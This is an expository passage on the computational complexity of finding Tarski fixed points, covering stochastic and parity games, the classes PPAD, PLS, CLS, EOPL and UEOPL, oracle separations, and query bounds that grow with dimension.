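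In general, a fixed point of the rounded map can be off by up to 1/(δn), by the bound for contractions in the section on Brouwer fixed points. Since δ is exponentially small, n must be exponentially large. The grid would have to be fine even without δ, because a row of m coins that must all come up heads has value 2^(−m) at its start. *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimension as N and the side length as 2 to the power of a polynomial in N.

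### Four related problems

In Shapley's stochastic games, two players choose actions simultaneously, and their actions determine a payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Later payoffs are discounted. The value of each state is the value of a zero-sum game whose payoffs include the values of the next states, so the equations are again monotone. Their solution can be irrational, and Etessami and colleagues reduce the problem of approximating it to Tarski.

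Mean-payoff games have no random moves and never end. Each edge carries a reward, and Max wants a high long-run average while Min wants a low one. If later rewards are discounted slightly enough, strategies that are optimal for the discounted total are also optimal for the average, and the discounted values satisfy monotone equations.

In a parity game, each node has a whole number, and Max wins if the largest number that the token visits infinitely often is even. Checking whether a program meets its specification often reduces to solving such a game. A parity game with N nodes becomes a mean-payoff game if each node with number p gets the reward (−N)^p, because the reward for the largest number on a cycle outweighs the rewards for all smaller numbers combined.

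ARRIVAL is the problem of deciding whether a train reaches its destination on a network where each junction has a switch that alternates between two outgoing tracks. The train may take exponentially many steps to get there. If it passes a junction five times, it takes one track three times and the other twice, so the numbers of visits to the junctions satisfy monotone equations. For N switches, Li and colleagues give a Tarski instance with dimension N and side length 2^N + 1.

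### What is known in late 2026

A polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski would have solved all these games in polynomial time, but for decades the best algorithms for most of them were much slower. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, describe simple stochastic games as one of the rare combinatorial problems in NP ∩ coNP without a known polynomial-time algorithm. There was a randomised subexponential algorithm for them, but every known deterministic algorithm took exponential time in the worst case.

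This changed in autumn 2026, though not through a fast algorithm for Tarski. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, solve mean-payoff games, and therefore parity games, in polynomial time. Their algorithm first solves discounted games. It keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees against the best possible opponent. Each round at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. The possible positive gaps lie in polynomially many narrow ranges, so the gap must reach zero after polynomially many rounds, however large the rewards are. The algorithm then chooses a discount small enough that the resulting strategies are also optimal for the average reward.

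The algorithm also allows a fixed number of random nodes, which it removes one at a time. If C in the four-node game is replaced by an endpoint worth x, the other equations give a = x and b = d = x/2, at least for x ≥ 0. Under its original equation, C would then be worth 1/2 + x/4, which exceeds x by 1/2 − 3x/4. This excess falls as x rises and reaches zero at the true value, x = 2/3. At x = 0.4 the excess is 0.2, so trying 0.4 shows that the true value is higher.

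The algorithm runs the solver for the smaller game with x left unknown. Whenever the solver has to compare two quantities that depend on x, the algorithm decides the comparison by running the solver again with x set to the value at which they are equal. Because of these extra runs, removing a random node roughly squares the running time. For a graph of size N with r random nodes, the total running time is N^(O(2^r)). This is polynomial for each fixed r, but with ten random nodes the exponent already contains a factor of about 1,000.

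Lu and colleagues cite an October 2026 OpenAI preprint with a quasi-polynomial algorithm for games with any number of random nodes. The algorithm takes 2^(O((log L)²)) steps on an input of length L. It covers Condon's games because they are a special case of stochastic mean-payoff games. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) had already shown that solving Condon's games and solving stochastic mean-payoff games are equivalent up to polynomial-time reductions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which would also solve Condon's games in polynomial time.

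These algorithms work only when the players take turns, so they do not cover Shapley's games, which *The Mystery Deepens* listed as an open problem in 2026. Gärtner and colleagues used Tarski fixed points to find a subexponential algorithm for ARRIVAL, but as of October 2026 Li and colleagues described whether the problem is in P as an open question.

Supermodular games reduce to Tarski, and Tarski reduces to them. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding their equilibria would therefore also solve Tarski, so the cryptographic evidence that Batziou and colleagues give against a polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski applies to these games too. The other games reduce to Tarski, but nobody has reduced Tarski to them. As far as we know, mean-payoff games could be easy even if Tarski is hard. A general Tarski instance can contain any circuit that computes a monotone map, whereas the equations for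 a mean-payoff game only discount values, add rewards and take maxima and minima.

A fast algorithm for ARRIVAL could still work by finding a Tarski fixed point, but it would have to use the particular form of the train's equations, because Li and colleagues proved that an algorithm that only queries the map cannot be fast for general monotone maps on grids of this size.

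## What would follow if the Tarski problem were PPAD-complete

The Tarski problem belongs to PLS as well as to PPAD, so a proof that it is PPAD-complete would also settle how the two classes are related:

1. The Tarski problem reduces to local search, as Etessami and colleagues proved.
2. If the Tarski problem is PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD reduces to it.
3. Chaining these reductions turns every problem in PPAD into a local search problem, so PPAD lies inside PLS.
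4. PPAD is then equal to PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems that belong to both.

This would be surprising, because most PPAD problems have no quantity that keeps improving. In the matching pennies example, Nash's map took the players around the equilibrium and back to their starting point, so no quantity could have risen at every step. If PPAD lay inside PLS, a fast program could still turn every game into a search in which some value rises at each step and every local optimum gives an equilibrium. Equilibria might remain hard to find, since a local search can take exponentially many steps.

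A reduction that calls a Tarski solver many times would have the same consequence, because repeated calls add no power for PLS.

### Where gradient descent stops

For a long time, the only known complete problems for PPAD ∩ PLS combined two unrelated problems. In one such problem, the input contains an instance of End-of-the-Line and an instance of a PLS-complete problem, and the task is to solve either one. Any problem in PPAD ∩ PLS reduces to this one, because we can translate any instance of it into instances of both and turn a solution to either into a solution to the original.

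Daskalakis and Papadimitriou wanted a more natural class, so in 2011 they defined CLS, for continuous local search. Its defining problem has two Lipschitz functions on a cube. The function g maps the cube to itself, as in Brouwer's theorem, and p gives each point a value. A solution is a point x where moving to g(x) lowers p by at most ε. They conjectured that CLS is smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS.

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that the two are equal. Their complete problem is based on gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a smooth function f. From a point x, the method moves to x − η∇f(x), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction where f rises fastest. If this leads outside the domain, the method moves to the nearest point in the domain instead. The task is to find a point that the next step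 moves by at most ε, which resembles Brouwer's problem. Another version resembles local search and asks for a point where the next step lowers f by at most ε. The paper shows that the two versions are equally hard.

For example, let f(x, y) = x² − y² on the unit square and let η = 1/4. Each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5, capping y at 1. From (1, 0.1), the method approaches (0, 1), where the boundary stops it. From (1, 0), it approaches (0, 0), where the gradient is zero even though f would fall if y increased. Both (0, 1) and (0, 0) are solutions.

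The hardness proof draws an End-of-the-Line graph in the unit square, with the nodes along the diagonal in numerical order. The function f falls along an edge to a higher-numbered node and rises along an edge to a lower-numbered one. On the path 0 → 4 → 2 from the eight-node example, f falls towards node 4 and then rises towards node 2. Gradient descent could therefore stop at node 4, which is not an endpoint. Fearnley and colleagues replace each such place with a maze that encodes the local search instance, so that gradient descent can stop there only at a solution of that instance.

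The problem is hard only if ε is exponentially small. For larger ε, gradient descent solves it in polynomial time, even in high dimension. Similarly, climbing solves the Tarski problem quickly unless the grid has long sides.

In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Babichenko and Rubinstein used the gradient descent result to show that finding mixed equilibria of these games is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. If the Tarski problem were PPAD-complete, every PPAD-complete problem would also be complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Finding a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game would then reduce to finding where gradient descent stops in a square.

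### Paths with a potential

*Further Collapses in TFNP* (2022) proves that PPAD ∩ PLS equals EOPL, the class of problems that reduce to a problem about paths called End-of-Potential-Line. Its input is an End-of-the-Line instance and a circuit that gives each node a whole number, its potential. A solution is either an endpoint other than the given start or an edge along which the potential does not rise.

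The steps of a local search can merge, which a potential line doesn't allow because each node has at most one incoming edge. The proof handles the merging within the End-of-the-Line instance, which it first rewrites as a matching. The left side has all N nodes, and the right side has copies of all except the given start. For each edge from x to y, x on the left is matched to y on the right, and each isolated node is matched to its own copy.

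In the eight-node example, the lines are 0–4, 4–2, 3–5, 6–7, 7–6 and 1–1. Nodes 2 and 5 on the left and node 3 on the right have no line, and these are exactly the solutions. So eight lines seem to enter the matching and seven seem to leave it, and finding where a line is missing solves the instance.

The proof can reduce any number of lines to N − 1 by chaining copies of this matching. It represents each candidate in the local search by a bundle of N − 1 parallel lines. When several steps lead to the same candidate, their bundles merge into one. Each possible predecessor has its own reserved place, so a program can follow the lines backwards as well as forwards.

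A line that breaks off during merging gives a solution of the End-of-the-Line instance, and a line that ends elsewhere gives a local optimum. Some bundles also start at candidates that no other candidate leads to. The proof removes these starts by joining each to its counterpart in a mirror image of the graph.

Since the Tarski problem is in both PPAD and PLS, it reduces to End-of-Potential-Line.

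### PPAD and PLS in the oracle model

Nobody can currently prove that PPAD is not contained in PLS, because such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In the oracle model, however, Morioka proved that End-of-the-Line does not reduce to local search, in *Classification of Search Problems and Their Definability in Bounded Arithmetic* (2001). Fearnley and colleagues credit this result to a 1998 paper by Beame and colleagues, but Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka note in *Relativized NP search problems and propositional proof systems* (2003) that the 1998 paper does not discuss PLS, and they name Morioka's work as the source.

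In this setting, an oracle returns the successor and predecessor of any node. The reduction may make polynomially many queries each time it computes a candidate's value or looks for a better neighbour. It may make polynomially many more to turn a local optimum into an endpoint.

To see why no such reduction works, let an adversary invent the graph as the queries arrive. The adversary never reveals an endpoint other than the given start. This is always possible while only polynomially many answers are in force, because there are exponentially many unused nodes to serve as successors and predecessors. Now follow the local search:

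1. At the current candidate, look for a better neighbour. The adversary's answers must agree with those that determined the current candidate's value.
2. If there is a better neighbour, move to it. Keep the answers that determined its value and discard the rest, so that the adversary may answer those queries differently later.
3. Repeat from the new candidate.

The value rises at every step and is bounded, so the search must reach a local optimum. At that point only polynomially many answers are fixed, and some complete graph agrees with all of them. The candidate is a local optimum in that graph, so the reduction must turn it into an endpoint. But the adversary can answer the remaining queries and complete the graph so that the node the reduction returns is not an endpoint, which means the reduction fails on this graph.

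The search can discard answers because whether a candidate is a local optimum depends only on that candidate and its neighbours.

Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka generalised the result to any existence principle that is stated without an order and fails in some infinite structure. End-of-the-Line qualifies because the infinite path 0 → 1 → 2 → … has no end. Tarski's theorem is about an ordered set, so the criterion does not apply to it.

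### What this rules out for Tarski

A black-box reduction runs the circuits it receives but does not examine their gates. The reduction from Tarski to local search is black-box because it only evaluates f. If there were also a black-box reduction from End-of-the-Line to Tarski, chaining the two would give a black-box reduction from End-of-the-Line to local search, which Morioka ruled out. So no black-box reduction can prove that the Tarski problem is PPAD-complete.

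Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka also proved that, in the oracle model, PLS does not lie inside PPA, which contains PPAD. The Tarski problem is therefore not PLS-complete under black-box reductions either.

The conjecture of Dang and colleagues concerns maps given as circuits, so these results do not refute it. A reduction could still use the circuit's gates. The reductions from End-of-the-Line to Sperner's and Brouwer's problems only evaluate the circuits S and P, but the hardness proofs for Nash equilibria turn each gate of a circuit into players or payoffs. A similar proof for Tarski would have to handle NOT gates, which are not monotone.

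A proof of PPAD-completeness would also have to show that PPAD lies inside PLS. Göös, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP*, point out that all known containments between these classes, including the surprising equalities for CLS and EOPL, also hold in the oracle model. A black-box separation therefore rules out proving this containment with existing techniques.

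Oracle separations have misled researchers before. IP is the class of questions for which a powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker in a conversation. It equals PSPACE, although some oracles make the two classes differ. In the conference version of their paper, Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka argue that comparing the two classes this way is unfair because they use an oracle differently. PPAD and PLS both use the oracle through ordinary polynomial-time programs, so Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka consider an oracle separation between PPAD and PLS more informative.

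### Complete for CLS, or in a smaller class

If the Tarski problem were complete for CLS, no classes would collapse. The problem is known to be in CLS, so proving completeness requires only a reduction to Tarski from End-of-Potential-Line or from the gradient descent problem. A potential line seems to have less structure than a monotone map, because the edges at one node put few limits on the rest of the graph, while the map's value at one point limits its values at all points above and below.

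The other possibility is that the Tarski problem belongs to a smaller class. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) introduced UEOPL for problems whose valid instances have only one solution. In the definition that Batziou and colleagues use, an instance consists of circuits S and P, as in End-of-the-Line, and a circuit V for the potential, with V(0) = 0. A solution is any of the following:

- A node x with P(S(x)) ≠ x, where a line ends.
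- An edge from x to S(x) along which V does not rise.
- A node x other than 0 with S(P(x)) ≠ x, where another line starts.
- Two different nodes x and y, neither of which is its own successor, such that V(x) = V(y) or V(x) < V(y) < V(S(x)).

The first is a proper solution and the others are violations. The last shows that x and y can't both be on a single line with rising potential, since y would then have to come before x, or at or after S(x).

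Suppose the nodes on the path 0 → 4 → 2 in the eight-node example have potentials 0, 3 and 5, and those on the path 3 → 5 have potentials 1 and 4. Nodes 2 and 5 are proper solutions, and node 3 is a violation because a second line starts there. Nodes 0 and 3 form another violation because the potential of node 3 lies between those of nodes 0 and 4. The cycle 6 → 7 → 6 also contains a violation because the potential cannot rise on both of its edges.

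An instance without violations has a single line, and its only solution is the other end of the line that starts at 0. In End-of-the-Line, finding the other end of that line is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. UEOPL avoids this difficulty by also accepting violations, which are all easy to check.

UEOPL lies inside EOPL, and good evidence suggests it is smaller. Göös and colleagues proved that EOPL does not reduce to UEOPL in the oracle model. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the oracle is a random function, an efficient program can generate EOPL instances that are hard on average for every algorithm that makes polynomially many queries. For UEOPL instances generated by any efficient program, polynomially many queries are enough to find a solution with probability at least 2/3, although the computation between queries may be slow.

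By the same collapse argument, if the Tarski problem were both CLS-complete and in UEOPL, then UEOPL would equal CLS. Black-box reductions can prove at most one of these two properties, CLS-completeness or membership in UEOPL.

### Members of UEOPL

Several well-studied problems are known to be in UEOPL:

- ARRIVAL, the problem about a train on a network of alternating switches.
- Finding the fixed point of a piecewise-linear contraction map.
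- Finding the sink of a high-dimensional cube whose edges have directions such that every face has exactly one sink.
- The P-matrix linear complementarity problem.
- A restricted version of the ham-sandwich problem, about cutting several sets of points at once, and a problem about cutting a pizza.

The input to a linear complementarity problem is a square matrix M and a vector q. The task is to find vectors w and z with no negative entries such that w = Mz + q and, in each coordinate, w or z is zero. If M and q are single numbers, M = 2 and q = −6 give the unique solution z = 3 and w = 0. But M = −1 and q = 1 give two solutions, one with z = 0 and w = 1 and the other with z = 1 and w = 0.

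M is a P-matrix if its determinant is positive and stays positive whenever we delete some rows and the matching columns. The solution is then unique for every q. Testing whether M is a P-matrix is coNP-complete, so the search problem also accepts one of these determinants that is not positive as an answer, just as the Tarski problem accepts a violation of monotonicity.

*End of Potential Line* (2018) obtains the line from Lemke's algorithm, a relative of the Lemke-Howson algorithm for games. Lemke's algorithm adds a variable and follows a path until this variable reaches zero. If M is a P-matrix, the variable falls at every step, so its negative can serve as the potential. The line can still be very long. *CLS* (2017) cites Murty's 1978 examples, on which such algorithms take exponentially many steps.

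### A unique fixed point in every slice

A monotone map can have many fixed points, so it is not clear how to turn the Tarski problem into a search along a single line. Fearnley and Savani (2024) showed in *Super Unique Tarski is in UEOPL* that this is possible for a restricted version, in which the monotone map has exactly one fixed point in every slice of the grid, including the whole grid. A slice consists of the points where some coordinates have given values, and on a slice the map changes only the remaining coordinates.

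It is not enough for the whole map to have a unique fixed point. On the two-by-two grid, let f send (1,1) to (1,2) and every other point to (2,2). This map is monotone and its only fixed point is (2,2). But in the slice where the second coordinate is 1, f leaves the first coordinate of both points unchanged, so the slice has two fixed points.

The problem needs a violation that shows when a slice has more than one fixed point. Fearnley and Savani use two points x and y such that x ≤ f(x) and f(y) ≤ y, but x ≤ y fails. If f is monotone, it has a fixed point at or above x and one at or below y. These cannot be the same point p, because then x ≤ p ≤ y. The violation therefore shows that f has at least two fixed points without finding either. For example, if f sends the numbers 1 to 4 to 1 and the numbers 5 to 8 to 8, then x = 5 and y = 4 are a violation.

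A solution to Super-Unique-Tarski is a fixed point of f, a violation of monotonicity, or a pair of this kind in some slice. Fearnley and Savani reduce it to one-permutation discrete contraction, which is UEOPL-complete. An instance of that problem gives a direction (up, down or zero) for each coordinate at each point. In the reduction, the direction is up if f raises the coordinate, down if f lowers it, and zero if f keeps it the same.

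In two dimensions, each row of a valid instance has exactly one point where the first direction is zero, and the second direction at that point leads towards the solution. A point where both directions are zero is a fixed point of f. The possible violations are as follows:

- Two points in the same row have first direction zero. They are two fixed points of one slice.
- Point a in one row and point b in the row above have first direction zero, but a points up and b points down. If a ≤ b, then f(a) ≤ f(b) fails in the second coordinate, which violates monotonicity. Otherwise, a and b are a pair that shows that f has more than one fixed point.
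- A direction leads out of the grid. This never happens, because f maps the grid to itself.

In higher dimensions, slices replace rows. If f has a unique fixed point in every slice, the new instance has no violations either, so the reduction preserves uniqueness.

Fearnley and Savani left open whether the Tarski problem is still in UEOPL when only the whole map must have a unique fixed point. In the other direction, Batziou and colleagues reduce UEOPL to Tarski, but in subexponential rather than polynomial time.

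Restricting the problem to maps with unique fixed points does not change the number of queries a deterministic algorithm needs. *The Mystery Deepens* describes how to convert any deterministic algorithm for maps with a unique fixed point in every slice into one that works for all monotone maps and makes the same number of queries. Suppose a query shows that f raises the first coordinate of (4,5). A general monotone map could still leave the first coordinate of (2,5) unchanged. But if the row containing both points has only one fixed point, that point must lie to the right of (4,5), so f must also raise the first coordinate of (2,5). The conversion gives the algorithm answers that always fit some map with a unique fixed point in every slice, even where f differs from that map.

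These answers can depend on the order of the queries, but a polynomial-time reduction would have to produce a single circuit that fixes the value at every point before the search begins. The conversion therefore does not show that the Tarski problem is in UEOPL.

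## How many queries a Tarski fixed point takes as the dimension grows

Recursive binary search finds a Tarski fixed point in k dimensions with about (log n)^k queries, because each additional coordinate multiplies the number of queries by log n. Dang and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm does better. Etessami and colleagues proved this for two dimensions and conjectured it for every constant k. The conjecture is false from three dimensions on, and by October 2026 better algorithms had reduced the exponent from k to about log k. Lower bounds published the same month show that the exponent must grow with log k. To keep the explanations short, we assume from here on that the map is monotone.

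### Any point that moves up or down

Binary search fixes the last coordinate at a middle value and searches that slice for a point whose other coordinates f leaves unchanged. The image of such a point always lies above or below it, which lets the search discard half of the grid. In *A faster algorithm for finding Tarski fixed points*, Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani point out that any point in the slice whose image is above or below it is enough. In the eight-by-eight example, the search used two queries in row 4, at (4,4) and (6,4). The first query was enough, because f sends (4,4) to (5,4), which is above it.

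Chen and Li later named the problem inside the slice Tarski*. Its input is a monotone map f on [n]^k and a label, plus or minus, for each point. Raising a point never changes its label from plus to minus. A solution is a point x with f(x) ≥ x and label plus, or with f(x) ≤ x and label minus. For a slice of a larger grid, the label is minus if the map lowers the fixed coordinate, and plus otherwise. A Tarski problem in k + 1 dimensions therefore takes at most about log n times as many queries as Tarski* in k dimensions.

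Every fixed point of f solves Tarski*, whatever its label, but there may be many other solutions. In two dimensions, finding a fixed point takes on the order of (log n)² queries, while Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani solve Tarski* with on the order of log n. Their algorithm keeps a shrinking rectangle that must contain a solution. Part of the saving comes from using the existence of certain points without locating them. Suppose d and b are in the same row, d to the left of b, both with label plus, and f moves them towards each other along the row. Then there is a point c between them whose first coordinate f leaves unchanged. Since c is above d in the partial order, its label is plus too. If f does not lower the second coordinate of c, then c is a solution. If f does lower it, c can serve as the upper corner of a smaller rectangle that contains a solution. Locating c would take another binary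 search, which the algorithm avoids.

With the outer binary search, this gives (log n)² queries in three dimensions, the same order as in two. For higher dimensions, the paper shows how to combine an algorithm for *a* dimensions with one for *b* dimensions into an algorithm for *a* + *b* dimensions. The number of queries it uses is roughly the product of the numbers the two algorithms use, so the exponents of log n add. Seven dimensions can be split into blocks of three, three and one, which gives an exponent of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

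Chen and Li found in 2022 that Tarski* can be split up in the same way. This takes fewer queries because the algorithm then runs the outer binary search only once. A seven-dimensional Tarski problem leads to Tarski* in six dimensions, which splits into three two-dimensional blocks. Each block contributes a factor of log n and the outer search contributes one more, so the exponent is 3 + 1 = 4.

### Why a single fixed point does not make the search easier

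Etessami and colleagues left open whether the search is easier when the map is guaranteed to have only one fixed point. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2023), in *Reducing Tarski to Unique Tarski (in the Black-box Model)*, proved that deterministic algorithms need just as many queries with this guarantee as without it. The same is true if every slice has exactly one fixed point. Later papers call such maps safe.

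The proof takes any algorithm for safe maps and runs it on an arbitrary monotone map f, changing some of the answers to its queries. Suppose f sends the numbers 1 to 4 to 1 and the numbers 5 to 8 to 8. A query at 4 shows that f lowers it. If f had only one fixed point, that point would be below 4, and f would have to lower every number above 4. So if the algorithm next asks about 6, which f raises, the reduction answers that 6 goes down. The algorithm then searches below 4 and finds 1, which is a fixed point of f. In higher dimensions the rules for changing answers are much more complicated, but the answers still always fit some safe map, and any point that the algorithm finds to be fixed is still a true fixed point of f.

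This result also helps in designing algorithms, because one can assume that the map is safe, and each answer then rules out more points. In the earlier example, f raises the first coordinate of (4,5), so a safe map must also raise the first coordinate of (1,5), (2,5) and (3,5). By monotonicity, it also raises the first coordinate of every point above these four in the same columns. One query therefore rules out 16 of the 64 points on the eight-by-eight grid. A general monotone map might still have a fixed point (a,b) among the 16. But then f(4,b) is at or above (5,b), so by monotonicity f(5,b) is too, and f has another fixed point at or above (5,b).

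*The Mystery Deepens* uses safe maps to solve Tarski* in three dimensions with on the order of log n queries, which gives (log n)² for Tarski in four. The algorithm keeps a set of candidates that must contain a solution, and looks for a point q with many candidates in each of two opposite octants around it. There are two cases:

- One octant is above q in every coordinate and the other is below it. The label of q decides which to drop. If it is plus, every point above q also has label plus. The climb from the bottom corner to the fixed point meets a solution as soon as it enters the region of plus labels, so the search can ignore the interior of that region.
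- One coordinate is lower in the first octant and higher in the second, and the other two coordinates are the other way round. The direction in which f moves that one coordinate of q then decides, as it did at (4,5).

The algorithm also queries the six neighbours of q to handle candidates that share a coordinate with q. Each round removes at least 1/1,600 of the remaining candidates. Since there are at most n³ candidates to begin with, the number of rounds is at most proportional to log n.

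### Halving the dimension

With three coordinates, one of these two cases always applies. With four, two coordinates may be lower and two higher, and then no single answer at q is enough to choose between the two regions. In *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, Chen, Gao, Li, Rubinstein and Yannakakis choose the region by solving a smaller instance of Tarski*.

Their algorithm keeps the points that could still be the fixed point of a safe map. Some of these candidates could have label minus, some could have label plus, and many could have either. If no candidate could have label minus, the answers so far reveal a solution. Suppose instead that, for some t, the last coordinate is at most t for every candidate that could have label minus and at least t for every candidate that could have label plus. The algorithm then solves Tarski* in the slice at height t, which has one dimension less.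 If f raises the last coordinate at the solution it finds, the fixed point is above the slice, where no candidate could have label minus, so the first case applies.

Bad pairs prevent such a separation. A bad pair is a possible minus x and a possible plus y where x has the larger last coordinate. There are at most n^(2k) bad pairs. By taking medians one coordinate at a time, the algorithm finds a point t, a group A of possible minuses and a group B of possible pluses, where A and B lie on opposite sides of t in every coordinate. Each of these k steps keeps at least half of the remaining bad pairs, so removing either A or B removes at least a fraction 1/2^k of all bad pairs.

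Group A is lower than group B in some coordinates and higher in the others. The smaller of these two sets has r coordinates, where r is at most k/2. If r = 0, the label of t determines which group to remove. Otherwise the algorithm keeps r − 1 of these coordinates free, fixes all others at their values in t, and solves Tarski* in r − 1 dimensions. The label records which way f moves the remaining coordinate of the smaller set. This gives a point where f either lowers none of the r coordinates or raises none of them. In a safe map, the first outcome rules out fixed points that are lower in some of the r coordinates and at least as high in all the others. The second rules out the reverse. Except for ties, which need extra care, this eliminates one of the two groups.

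Removing all the bad pairs takes at most about 2k · 2^k · log n rounds, each with one call in at most k/2 − 1 dimensions. For a Tarski problem in 100 dimensions, the outer binary search leaves a Tarski* problem in 99 dimensions, and the successive calls are in 48, 23, 10, 4 and 1 dimensions. Each of these five steps contributes a factor of log n, as do the outer search and the final one-dimensional problem, so the exponent of log n is 7. In general, the number of queries is at most on the order of 5^k · (log n)^e, where e = 1 + ⌈log((k + 2)/3)⌉. For k ≥ 3, e is at most ⌈log k⌉.

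The table gives the exponent of log n from each of these algorithms.

| | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 7 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
| *A faster algorithm for finding Tarski fixed points* | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 67 |
| Chen and Li | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 51 |
| *The Mystery Deepens* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 34 |
| *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

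The last two rows count only queries. Both algorithms choose their queries by counting candidates or pairs of candidates, which can take time exponential in log n even in a fixed dimension. By contrast, the algorithm of Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani runs in polynomial time in every fixed dimension.

### A path with ribs

The lower bound of (log n)² in two dimensions comes from herringbone functions, a family of monotone maps that Etessami and colleagues constructed. In each map, a hidden path called the spine runs from the bottom left corner of the grid to the top right, one step up or to the right at a time. The fixed point lies on the spine, and the map moves the remaining points on the spine one step along it towards the fixed point. A point above the spine moves one step right and one step down, and a point below it moves one step left and one step up.

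A query on the spine shows in which direction along it the fixed point lies, which is one step of a binary search, while a query off the spine shows only which side the spine is on. An algorithm needs on the order of log n such steps, and each requires on the order of log n queries to find the spine, provided the spine is irregular enough that knowing one stretch doesn't help with the next.

*The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) gives the variant in which the count is easiest to follow. It divides the numbers from 1 to m(m + 1) into m + 1 intervals of length m. Interval i has a hidden number p_i and a bit that is visible only at p_i. The bit is 1 for the first J intervals and 0 for the rest, and the map's only fixed point is (p_J, p_(J+1)).

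Evaluating the map at a point requires at most four lookups in these intervals. Looking up any number in interval i except p_i shows only which side of that number p_i is on. An adversary can always answer so that the longer part of the interval remains, so learning an interval's bit takes about log m lookups. Finding J takes about log m bits. An algorithm therefore needs at least about (log m)²/4 queries, where log m is about half of log n.

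For years nobody could prove a lower bound with an exponent of log n above 2 in any dimension. Brânzei, Phillips and Recker extended the herringbone functions to k dimensions, but in their bound, on the order of k(log n)²/log k, the dimension affects only the factor multiplying (log n)². Once four dimensions also turned out to need only (log n)², it seemed possible that f(k) · (log n)² queries were enough in every dimension, for some function f. *The Mystery Deepens* raised this possibility in the spring of 2026. Four papers ruled it out in October, and Zólomy mentions that several of the new lower bounds had AI-assisted proofs.

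### Hiding the answers inside other Tarski problems

In the two-dimensional bound, each answer of an outer binary search is hidden at a number that takes another binary search to find. The new idea is to hide each answer at the fixed point of another Tarski problem. If the combined map is still monotone, it defines a harder Tarski problem, which can be used in the same way again. The version in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* has three steps.

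The first step takes a monotone map H on [n]^k with a single fixed point p and builds a map on 2k coordinates. The mirror image of a point z replaces each coordinate z_i by n + 1 − z_i. The new map applies H to the first k coordinates. On the other k, it takes the mirror image, applies H, and takes the mirror image again. This map is monotone, and its only fixed point is p followed by the mirror image of p. With k = 1 and n = 3, the possible fixed points are (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and none of them is above another. The same holds in general because the coordinates of every possible fixed point add up to k(n + 1).

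The second step hides a bit c at the fixed point. Every other point gets the bit 0 if it is at or below some possible fixed point, and 1 otherwise. If the fixed point in the small example is (2,2), points below it, such as (1,2), have bit 0, and points above it, such as (2,3), have bit 1. So raising a point never lowers its bit, whether c is 0 or 1. Only a query at the fixed point reveals c.

This would fail without the mirroring. Suppose that p and q were both possible fixed points, with p below q. A point between them would need bit 1 if p were the fixed point and c were 1, but bit 0 if q were the fixed point and c were 0. Either value of the bit would therefore rule out one of these cases.

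In the third step, the hidden bits become the answers in a binary search for a secret number t between 1 and m. There are m maps H_1, …, H_m, and the hidden bit c_i of H_i is 1 if i ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The mirrored maps occupy m boxes along the diagonal of a larger grid, so every point of one box is below every point of the next. An extra coordinate, the selector, determines which box is in use, and the hidden bits should push the selector towards t.

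A single selector that moves in both directions would break monotonicity. At the top corner of box 2 it would have to move up to 3, because the fixed point of that box is lower and might have to send it there. At the bottom corner of box 3 it would have to move down to 2 for the opposite reason. But the bottom corner of box 3 is above the top corner of box 2. The construction therefore uses two selectors, a and b, each with its own group of 2k coordinates. When both groups are at the fixed points of their boxes, the new value of a is b − 1 + c_b and the new value of b is a + c_(a+1), apart from adjustments at the ends of the range. If t = 3, this gives:

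| a and b | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

Both selectors stay where they are only if a = b = t, so the whole map has exactly one fixed point. The map has 4k + 2 coordinates and side length mn. An algorithm needs about log m hidden bits to find t, and must solve one of the smaller problems to get each bit. Repeating the construction from two dimensions gives lower bounds with exponent 3 in 10 dimensions, 4 in 42 and 5 in 170. These bounds also hold for randomised algorithms that always return a fixed point.

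### Three parallel results

Liu and Wang independently proved a similar theorem in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*. They use only one selector, giving it three positions for each pair of neighbouring boxes so that its direction changes gradually. They also show that an algorithm gains nothing by switching between small problems before finishing them. Their adversary tracks how much work remains in each small problem, and the lower bound is still the number of queries needed per bit multiplied by the number of bits.

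Li and colleagues proved their bound for quantum algorithms, which can query many points in superposition. The bound also holds for ordinary algorithms, including randomised ones that sometimes fail. The construction needs no separate coordinate for the selector. Li and colleagues also chained t hard instances so that both the dimension and the lower bound grow by a factor of about t. This gives a bound on the order of k(log n)² for every k ≥ 4. The best earlier quantum bound in high dimensions was on the order of k log n, from *Quantum Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2026).

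Zólomy's construction doesn't use the mirroring. It has three groups of coordinates, which settle in three consecutive boxes. The map in each box has its own hidden position, and the outer search gets its answers by checking whether the positions in two neighbouring boxes sum to at least a certain threshold. Each step therefore only triples the dimension.

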